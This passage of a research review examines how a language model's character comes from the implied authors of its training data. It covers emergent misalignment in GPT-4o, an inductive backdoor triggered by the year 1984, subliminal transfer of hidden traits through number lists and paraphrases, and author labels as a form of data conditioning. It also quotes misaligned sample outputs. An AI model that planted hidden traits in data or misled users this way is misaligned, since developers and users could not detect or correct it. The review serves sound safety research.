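Marks and colleagues say they are unsure about the last point. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only acts the part of the Assistant; at the other, it is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters. In between, post-training might teach the network to switch between characters in a way that serves a purpose none of them has. The researchers imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice as a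 liar, or to play Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads people although neither character lies, and training on text by scrupulously honest authors would not prevent this.

One experiment by Marks and colleagues shows preferences spreading beyond the Assistant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same network typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across many variants of the test. A strict version of the theory, in which post-training only changes the model's beliefs about the Assistant, has trouble explaining this result because the model was writing as the user.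 Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into other voices, and do not think the experiment decides between them.

They also expect that much heavier post-training could make personas a worse guide to behaviour, although they noticed no such decline during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

The persona features found by Wang and colleagues are the best-known evidence that narrow training can strengthen a character the model already had. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one to each question. Copies of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those fine-tuned on the correct answers did not.

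To find out what had changed, they ranked the model's features by how much their activity rose after the harmful training, then steered the model with the top thousand. Turning up the "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the comparison.

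They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding its own wrong answers instead of giving it bad answers to imitate, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning it sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". A reward carries far less information than a text, so the model can hardly have learned a whole character from the rewards and more likely had it already.

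The character can also be sarcastic or satirical. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment, six related to sarcasm, satire or similar writing, such as scathing reviews. Obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, tended to activate features for satire, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. This makes sense if the model is inferring a writer, because a person who gives absurd advice is probably joking, while one who hides bad advice among technical details may mean harm. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment, but this might be because the scoring treated satirical answers as incoherent and excluded them.

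Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, and with code it took 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the measured misalignment was still zero. This is roughly what we would expect if the model gradually updated toward a bad character before its answers changed. The 25% figure fits the invented advisers less well, since someone who is right three times out of four looks more careless than malicious.

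### Old bird names and two Terminators

Bad advice is harmful in itself, so when a model is trained on it, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned something about the adviser or has generalised from the harm. Harmless training text makes a cleaner test. Marks and colleagues describe two results from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a December 2025 study by Betley and colleagues.

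In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds could answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States had 38 states. An ordinary content filter would not remove a list of old bird names, because nothing in it is harmful. On the persona account, the model infers from the names that the speaker lives in the 19th century, and then answers other questions as that speaker would.

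This is good evidence that a model can pick up a whole set of beliefs from a few details, but it does not show that the model represents a person. Old bird names occur alongside other 19th-century facts in 19th-century books, so a supporter of the text-only view could explain the result as ordinary association.

The other result is harder to explain as trained behaviour spreading to similar behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to respond like the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator in that film. The training answers came from a well-behaved character, but the model had evidently connected them with a name and a history that included bad behaviour.

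Something similar could in principle happen with real authors. Suppose a famous philanthropist turns out to have stolen the money they gave away. A model trained on the philanthropist's generous letters might connect them with reports of the theft elsewhere in its training data. Choosing authors for the good character their writing shows would therefore be risky when they are recognisable and have bad reputations. Nobody seems to have tested this with real people's letters.

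Both results also show that models infer more about an author than moral character. A 19th-century naturalist may have been scrupulously honest and still have held views about women or empire that developers would not want in an assistant. A model trained on virtuous authors would also learn their opinions and the traits of their period and class, unless other texts showed that people can be virtuous without these.

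### Answers in an evil voice

Su and colleagues tried to separate a bad character from bad information. They took user questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues' data. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 new answers in each subject under a fixed instruction to be an evil assistant. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), on these answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice.

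The models trained on evil answers scored much higher for misalignment across varied prompts than the models trained on incorrect advice, which scored near zero. Training on evil answers also barely affected scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while training on incorrect advice lowered them. So the misalignment was probably not a side effect of damage to the models' abilities, which is one of the mundane explanations Gupta and colleagues want researchers to rule out.

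The comparison controls for topic but not for overt harmfulness. GPT-5 was instructed to show "overt malice", and its answers do. When a user asks about ankle pain after cold showers, for example, the evil answer expresses delight that the pain could become chronic and recommends letting it get worse. A merely mistaken answer would do neither. The two datasets therefore differ in open cruelty as well as in implied character, and a content filter could easily detect the cruelty.

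The scoring widens the gap because Su and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if it shows clear intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or plainly unethical acts. Incorrect advice doesn't count. A model that has learned to state bad intentions will therefore score high, but one that gives dangerous advice without stating them may score zero.

The near-zero result for incorrect advice is also surprising. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models as small as 14 billion parameters, the size of Su and colleagues' larger model, reached 40% misalignment while remaining almost always coherent. The data and judges differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Su and colleagues' baseline was unusually weak.

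A better experiment would vary the voice and the advice separately. Some answers would give sound medical advice in a cruel voice, and others would give dangerous advice in a kind, professional one. If the author's implied character is what matters, the cruel but sound answers should cause broad misalignment, and the kind but dangerous ones should do so only if the model recognises that the advice is dangerous. The study shows only that a model trained on overtly malicious answers becomes overtly malicious on other subjects too.

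### One persona or several

If harmful training gives a model a bad character, that character should show in how the model describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on six harmful datasets. They measured how harmfully each model answered 350 questions, counting the worst of ten attempts at each. In 150 trials, they also gave each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

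| Fine-tuning data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

All the models behaved badly, but only those in the first row described themselves that way. The other three always chose the description of a well-behaved system. The difference appeared again when Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its own answers beside a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on risky financial advice picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The model trained on insecure code picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

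A supporter of the persona account can reply that the character a model infers may itself be a hypocrite, such as a swindler who describes himself as a trusted adviser and denies having sent the incriminating letter. Marks and colleagues also never claimed that the Assistant was a single coherent character. But the persona selection model did not predict that training on bad legal advice would produce a hypocrite while training on bad medical advice would produce an open villain. A preliminary look at the models' internal activity also found that harmful behaviour and self-description lay along almost unrelated directions. This suggests that training can shift one without the other, which would be odd if both came from the same character. Most of the tests used one model, though a larger Llama model showed a similar split on the two tests that the researchers repeated.

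### Choosing texts by their implied author

The experiments illustrate why the implied author would matter more than the actual one. GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote the harmful answers because safety researchers asked them to. The researchers meant no harm to the people supposedly asking for advice, and as far as anyone knows, neither did the two models. The models fine-tuned on these answers still became misaligned. Calling GPT-5 an evil author while it followed the instruction would mean using "author" for the character that the text displays.

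In terms of the odds, the natural score for a text is

*s*(*x*) = log [P(*x* | good persona) / P(*x* | bad persona)]

A developer could estimate it by prompting a model to write as each kind of person and comparing how well each version predicts the text. This resembles the "canary" method that Chen and colleagues tried for weapons information and would need similar testing on real web pages. The swindler's soup recipe would score about zero, so the developer would have no reason to drop it. The honest reporter's account of the fraud should score above zero even though it quotes the fraudsters' script, provided the scoring model distinguishes the reporter's words from the fraudsters'. A kind humorist's mock guide to swindling one's grandmother might score badly, especially if the model failed to recognize it as a joke.

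The score would also depend on the text around an example. For instance, insecure code is much weaker evidence of malice if the instruction asks for it, which is the idea behind inoculation prompting.

The hardest cases are successful deceptions. A skilled swindler's letter to a pensioner sounds warm and responsible, and a weak classifier would infer a kind adviser. A more capable model might recognize that the promised returns are impossible and infer a swindler. The developer therefore needs a filter at least as good at inferring authors as the model in training, or the model will learn from a character that the filter failed to detect. As models improve at this, the author they infer should also resemble the actual one more closely, because they will pick up more clues to the writer's real character.

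## The view that authors leave traces a content check cannot find

On this view, a text can carry traces of its author that no reader would notice, and a model trained on the text can pick up some of the author's traits from those traces. Developers should therefore keep track of where their data came from, even when nothing in it looks wrong. The strongest evidence comes from model-written text, which developers increasingly use to train other models.

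### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues published the central study of subliminal learning in *Nature* in April 2026. Their best-known experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Given 693, 738, 556, for example, it might add 347, 982.
3. They throw out any answer that contains a reference to owls.
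4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists that remain. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The researchers saw the effect with computer code as well as numbers.

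The researchers also trained students on numbers generated by a misaligned teacher. These students gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Live Science's article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one student's reply to a user who was fed up with their husband.

Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, gave Live Science an analogy. A professor teaches underwater basket weaving and talks about nothing else, but some of the students pick up the professor's private drinking and gambling habits. The analogy leaves out that subliminal learning happens mainly when the teacher and the student are the same model.

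Identical texts still teach a model the same thing, but a teacher told to love owls writes slightly different numbers, and the student learns from the difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for that difference in small open models. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then drew numbers at random with those frequencies to make new lists with no pattern in the order. Students trained on the new lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, a model with 160 million parameters, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo. Much of the trace in the smallest models is therefore just a slight preference for certain numbers. The order seems to matter more in larger models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across the answers of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, the effect shrank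 sharply.

### The theorem about a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why it matters that the teacher and student are copies of the same model. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates it: one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about.

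A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let *θ*₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and let *t* be the small change that gave the teacher its love of owls. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some prompt change when its parameters change slightly. On that prompt, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jt*. If the student takes one step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

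*s* = *η JᵀJt*

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

*s* · *t* = *η* ‖*Jt*‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt, even if it is about numbers. If *t* was a training step that increased the model's preference for owls, a step in a similar direction will also slightly increase the student's.

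*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the same effect in a small "teacher" network that sorts its inputs into ten classes. The teacher also has extra "ghost" outputs. Nobody trains these directly, but they change during training because they share the network's inner layers. A student network with the same starting weights is trained on random noise to copy only the ghost outputs, but it picks up some of the teacher's ability to classify.

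The theorem covers a single tiny step, whereas fine-tuning takes many larger ones. It also allows the inner product to be zero or too small to matter, so it doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of what happens in real language models. The researchers found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its internal activity. Training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also tested 16 animals in the model Qwen and found four, including raccoons and frogs, for which steering never produced the preference. Those four preferences did not transfer through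 numbers either.

### When the teacher and the student differ

The proof fails if the two models start from different parameters. The difference between their outputs then reflects everything that sets them apart, not just the preference for owls, and the student's *J* is no longer the same as the teacher's. Blank and colleagues found signs of this in Qwen and OLMo. They gave both models the same traits and steered each with its own vector for the trait. The steering helped a model predict numbers it had written itself under that trait, but made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's.

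*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the teacher's bias can pass to a student only if the two models share a starting point. On its account, the teacher scrambles its bias into numbers almost as a random network would, so only a student that scrambles the same way can recover it.

Tang and colleagues later showed that a shared start is not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students under varied settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student.

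| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance can't explain these counts, but most of the rises between different models are tiny. Pythia's strongest cross-model results also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability. But when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage.

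Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning matters much in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at an intermediate matrix size (or "rank") and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the system prompt it was trained with, but only 12.9% of the time with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

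Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, answered the first of these claims. Feng tuned the learning rate for each rank, used up to a million examples, and found the effect at every rank and when training all the weights. Variety mattered more than repetition. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists taught the preference less well than two passes over 25,800. The effect's dependence on the prompt is still a limit, but it would give little protection to a company that trains and deploys a model with one fixed system prompt.

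### The same meaning in different words

Experiments with lists of numbers are weak evidence about ordinary prose, because such lists have little meaning to begin with. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested sentences whose meaning they held fixed. They asked GPT-4.1 nano to write a faithful paraphrase of each of 1,000 sentences about subjects such as microscopes and software updates. In one condition they told the model in its instructions that it loved dolphins, and in another they gave it no such instructions. A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers dropped any that scored 0.95 or below or contained a word connected with dolphins. A third model applied the same test to a sample of the remaining paraphrases and rejected only about 2%.

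They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases each and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times per question. The copy trained on the dolphin lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the copy trained on neutral ones. The rise was 11.1 points for eagles and less than three points for elephants and wolves. The 3.6-point rise for owls could have been chance.

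In a second experiment, the sentences insulted the animal, as in "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." The teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased these insults accurately, yet its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles the rise was 12.8 points. The researchers found a softened or reversed insult in at most 0.3% of the paraphrases they checked.

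This result is a little less surprising than it sounds. Training on insults paraphrased by a neutral teacher didn't make the student like dolphins any less, so a model seems to learn little from paraphrases about whether to agree with the sentence. The insults therefore probably didn't counteract the hidden preference. Gisler and colleagues also inspected by hand only paraphrases that the third model had flagged, and they accept that slight differences in meaning may have remained. But they looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used unusually often and found nothing revealing. For example, "wave" appeared five times instead of once, but in contexts such as sound waves.

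A content classifier that scores only what a text means must give the same score to two faithful paraphrases of a sentence. It therefore can't tell the dolphin lover's paraphrase from the neutral one, however accurate it becomes. A faint difference of this kind would mean that author filters and content filters are not equivalent.

Other data passes a content check simply because the check is too narrow. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning answers to economics questions. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation, but the model's views shifted on criminal justice and the environment too. Unlike the dolphin paraphrases, this dataset has a slant that someone reading all of it would probably notice, so a better content check could catch it.

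### Hidden effects in data that nobody tampered with

Subliminal effects do not require a biased author. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced them by selecting from an ordinary preference dataset. Each entry in such a dataset has a prompt *p*, a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻. The researchers wrote an instruction *s*, such as one to answer in Spanish, and used a model to score every entry:

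*w* = [log P(*r*⁺ | *s*, *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *s*, *p*)] − [log P(*r*⁺ | *p*) − log P(*r*⁻ | *p*)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the preferred response when it has the instruction, and the second measures that preference without it. A high score means the instruction strengthens the preference, even if neither response has any visible connection to Spanish. The researchers kept the highest-scoring entries and trained a student on them without the instruction. The selected data contained no Spanish, but the student answered in Spanish. The method also produced the persona of an evil ruler and a fondness for particular animals.

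Lecture notes by Syla and Li (2026), also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain how this can work. Almost any text is very slightly more or less likely under a given instruction, and if a developer keeps enough texts that differ in the same direction, their small effects on the model add up. Suppose each text pushes the model towards Spanish by 0.02 on average, with random variation of 1 either way. The total push from 100 texts is 2, which is too small to distinguish from random variation of about 10. From 10,000 texts it is 200, against variation of about 100. A single text would push towards Spanish barely more than half the time, so checking texts one by one is nearly useless.

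These effects transfer between model families more easily than those carried by numbers. Syla and Li's explanation is that different models represent the same prompt and response in similar ways, so texts that push one model towards Spanish tend to push another the same way.

This work suggests that choosing authors may not solve the problem. The people and models that wrote the responses were not trying to spread Spanish, and a check on their character would have found nothing wrong. The hidden effect came from whoever selected the data. An author filter also selects data, so it could push a model in directions that the filter's designers never considered.

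### Tracking where data came from

Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records of where data came from and testing the model that generated it for undesirable traits, though they tried neither safeguard. Cloud and colleagues write that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. Questioning a misaligned teacher may reveal its misalignment even when the numbers it generates do not. But the tests have to cover the right trait, and they cannot be run on an anonymous web page's generator, because nobody knows what it is.

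In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) show how much such a record would have to include. They wrote good and bad answers for three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then fine-tuned models on the bad answers for one combination of topic and task. The resulting emergent misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. Models trained on bad medical advice, for instance, tended to give bad financial advice more than bad medical summaries.

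They then used such models as teachers, with harmless prompts and three kinds of training:

- In ordinary fine-tuning, the student learned from answers that the teacher had written.
- In off-policy distillation, the student matched the teacher's full probabilities for each next token of those answers.
- In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers, and the teacher only supplied the probability that it would have given to each token.

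Misalignment passed to the student in all three cases, and it was stronger with either kind of distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, for example by using mathematics problems or answers written by another model, the amount of misalignment the student inherited changed. Where the misalignment appeared most strongly still depended on the teacher.

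In on-policy distillation, the student writes every word it trains on, so a record of authors would show nothing unusual. This and the selection experiments mean that a useful record has to name every model that wrote, scored or selected the data. In the same distillation study, students that learned from an aligned teacher regained their alignment.

### Finding the trace without reading for meaning

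A content check that doesn't rely on meaning can sometimes find traces that a reader can't see. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) search for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given dataset. They prove that, under mild conditions and with enough unfiltered data, the teacher model's real instruction fits the data better than any other. Their method only approximates this search, but on lists of numbers from teachers told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered named the right animal. The method also worked on data chosen with Aden-Ali and colleagues' score, including when one model scored the data and a different model learned from it.

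Egan and colleagues look for the trace in the student's weights instead. One teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the original model on each. Every copy changes in its own way as it learns its task, but the teacher's hidden trait should change them all similarly. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and *S* is the matrix that describes how the changes vary between copies, then

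*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄

gives more weight to whatever is consistent across the copies and less to whatever varies. The researchers can exaggerate this direction and see what the model starts talking about. In their tests it brought up the hidden animal in answers on unrelated subjects, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of ability at the tasks.

Unlike testing the teacher, the method does not require guessing what the trait might be. But it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. If applied to one person's writing on several subjects, it might find only a habit of using semicolons. Researchers have also tested training data attribution on subliminal data. This technique tries to identify the individual examples behind a behaviour.

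### How far this reaches human authors

Cloud and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect the same from human writers. A swindler and a language model have no parameters in common, so they lack the shared starting point from which training on his recipes could move the model towards him. Blank and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to people either. The owl signal exists because the part of a model that represents owls also happens to affect which numbers it chooses, and a person's brain would affect that choice differently, if at all.

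People leave statistical traces in what they write. *Latent human traits in the language of social media* (2018) inferred psychological traits from the words and phrases in millions of messages by tens of thousands of users. If a classifier can detect such traits, a language model can probably detect them too.

However, a trait can be detectable in a dataset without being passed on to a model trained on it. Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's favourite animal from some datasets that had no effect on the student's preferences. Blank and colleagues steered some teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those vectors too, without acquiring any recognisable trait. Suppose the swindler uses a lot of exclamation marks. A classifier could identify his recipes by them, and a model trained on the recipes would learn to use more of them. It would become less honest only if it already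 associated exclamation marks with dishonesty, presumably because of other texts in its training data. The effect would then come from the kind of author the style suggests, so recipes by an honest enthusiast with the same punctuation would make the model just as dishonest.

The best-known result on personal style fits this description. *Training on non-political but Trump-style text* used 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace. GPT-4o-mini rewrote them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets, and a check for political slant rated almost all the rewrites neutral. After fine-tuning on the rewrites, GPT-4.1 gave much more authoritarian answers on a political questionnaire. Trump wrote none of the training text, so it could not have contained traces of his character. The model presumably recognised the style and associated it with politics described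 elsewhere in its training data. One commenter pointed out that subliminal learning from GPT-4o-mini could also explain the result, and the experiment didn't rule this out.

*Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, a small Stanford project, looked for such traces in data from real people and found almost none. The researchers trained copies of a model on the preferences of raters from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico, using only neutral conversations. The copies differed slightly in punctuation and length, but none reliably moved towards the opinions of its raters' country. The evidence is weak because there were only about 600 comparisons per country and the model had only half a billion parameters. The raters also chose between texts written by models rather than writing their own.

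The log-linear score is the most promising way to extend these experiments to human authors, because it works on text that no biased model wrote. Like the score for implied authors, it could compare how well a model predicts each recipe in a large collection with and without the instruction "you are a swindler". A single recipe would score about zero, but if recipes by known swindlers scored slightly higher on average than those by honest cooks, even after matching for topic and style, the small effects might add up in training. Nobody appears to have tried this. A developer with such a score would again not need to know who wrote each recipe.

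## The view that authors should be labelled and their texts kept

On this view, a developer who distrusts an author should keep the author's texts, put a label describing the author in front of each one, and later ask the model to write under a good label. The swindler's soup recipe and his letters to pensioners would both stay in the corpus with "dishonest author" above them. The model could learn from them how to make soup and what fraud looks like, without writing like a swindler by default.

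Let *a* be the label and *x* the text. The loss on each text is then

- −log *p*_θ(*x*) in ordinary training, whatever the label would be;
- −log *p*_θ(*x*) under filtering if *a* is good, and zero if *a* is bad, because the model never sees the text;
- −log *p*_θ(*x* | *a*) in training with labels.

After training with labels, the developer samples text from *p*_θ(*x* | good). If the model had learned perfectly, this would give the same mix of texts as filtering. In the earlier example, manipulative authors wrote 3,000 of the 10,000 texts about personal finance. An ordinary model would write a manipulative pitch 6.7% of the time. A model trained only on the honest authors' texts would do so 1% of the time, as would a labelled model given the label "honest". With the label "manipulative", the labelled model would do so 20% of the time.

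The choice between filtering and labelling therefore depends on their side effects. The model trained on labelled texts also learns from 2,340 neutral guides and 60 candid accounts that the filter would drop. But it can still write like a manipulative author if given that label, and without a label it goes back to writing pitches 6.7% of the time.

### From control codes to good and bad markers

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text that began with "control codes". A code might be Wikipedia, Reviews or the name of one of 45 Reddit forums. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene under the code for horror stories and a positive review under the code for reviews. Some texts had their web address as a code. When the researchers invented a CNN address about a meeting between the American president and the British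 prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair if the address was dated 2007, and about Trump and May if it was dated 2018.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse to estimate which source was most likely to have produced a sentence. This would be a poor way to label anonymous authors, because even a change in punctuation could change the result. For "Global warming is a lie", the top source was a forum for unpopular opinions if the sentence ended with a full stop, and a forum for simple explanations if it didn't. The researchers warn that the method shows which sources contain similar language, not whether a statement is true.

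In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels to reduce unwanted output, an approach they call conditional training. They pretrained small, 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens. In one experiment, a classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it based on the score. They then prompted the trained model with the "good" marker. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Two further experiments targeted personal information, such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a style guide.

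Filtering also came first or second at reducing unwanted output in all three experiments, and it beat the markers on code style. However, in the experiments on personal information and code, it moved the model's predictions further from those of GPT-3, a much more capable model, than any other method did. The researchers treat this distance as a sign of lost ability. Markers also worked better when used from the start of training. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout and 0.0018 when the researchers introduced them halfway through.

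These markers described sentences, not authors. An insult got the bad marker whoever wrote it, so if an honest reporter quoted a racist, the classifier would probably mark the quotation bad and the rest of the article good. Korbak and colleagues also found that marking every sentence worked substantially better than marking whole documents. A developer could repeat an author label for every sentence, but it would be the same each time, so it couldn't show how the sentences differ.

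### Web addresses as labels

Almost every web page has an address, so addresses are the easiest way to label where a text came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of the website before each document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of pretraining. They computed the loss only on the document. For the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, they left the addresses out so the model would also work without them.

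A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding addresses cut the data needed by a third. The gain appeared in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on three corpora. The cooldown was essential because a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged only 50.3% when the researchers tested it without them.

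Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each experiment, but later work found a similar reduction in the training data needed. Both *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) and *Beyond URLs* (2025) report that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them. The developers of at least one large open model now put labels of this kind in front of each text, giving its type, language, domain and source (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026).

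The addresses also gave the researchers some control over the finished model. When they put "en.wikipedia.org" at the start of the prompt, the model's text was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's text with no address. The same address made the ordinary model less toxic too, but by a smaller amount. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. An address the researchers made up, "factquizmaster.com", also helped.

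The saving in data came mainly from labels that marked which documents belonged together, and didn't depend on the model learning which websites were reliable. The average score was still 56.7% when the researchers replaced every address with a random string, and topic labels written by another model did almost as well, at 56.6%. The later studies are less clear about labels other than addresses. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no speedup from quality scores. *Beyond URLs* did find one when the scores were fine-grained enough, but adding them to addresses brought no further gain.

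The result with random strings suggests a way to label authors with little work. A developer could give each author an arbitrary number, train on everything, and then judge only the few authors whose numbers the model would write under. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Gao and colleagues did not report whether random strings could steer a model's output as well as real addresses.

### Why labels can hurt with short prompts

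In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that labels can also make a model worse. They built 32 artificial grammars by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, and trained small models on sentences from all of them. Half the sentences had labels that revealed the first one, three or five choices, and the other half had no labels. They then gave each model the beginnings of unlabelled sentences and counted how often it finished them grammatically.

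| Length of prompt | No labels in training | One choice labelled | Three choices labelled | All five labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 80% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 82% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 tokens | 83% | 86% | 86% | 82% |

With a five-token prompt, detailed labels made the model perform very badly. With longer prompts, partial labels improved its performance by a few points, and complete labels made little difference.

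Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the task in two. To continue a prompt *x* with some text *y* when there is no label, a model has to work out which label would fit and then write accordingly:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*)

Training with labels gives the model a lot of practice at predicting text given a label, but much less at inferring the label, because the label is already supplied. A long prompt contains enough clues for even a model with little practice to infer the label, and the model then benefits from having learned to predict text well given that label. A short prompt contains few clues, so the model infers the label badly.

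This could be a problem for an assistant, since people often ask one-line questions. A model trained with detailed author labels might be bad at working out from "Is this fund safe?" what sort of author should answer. Gao and colleagues' main tests could easily have missed the problem because every prompt included five worked examples. The simplest remedy is to supply the good label every time. In the grammar study, models predicted text much better with the label than without it. A cooldown might also help, but Higuchi and colleagues didn't test one. They mixed labelled and unlabelled sentences throughout training.

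### Learning which sources to trust

A label may also change how much a model learns from a text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies mixed with seven times as much junk. The junk greatly reduced the number of facts the models could store unless training went on for much longer. Adding one special token to every biography, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, partly reversed this loss, even though nothing in the training data explained the token. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. However, distinguishing honest authors from plausible liars is much harder than separating facts from random junk.

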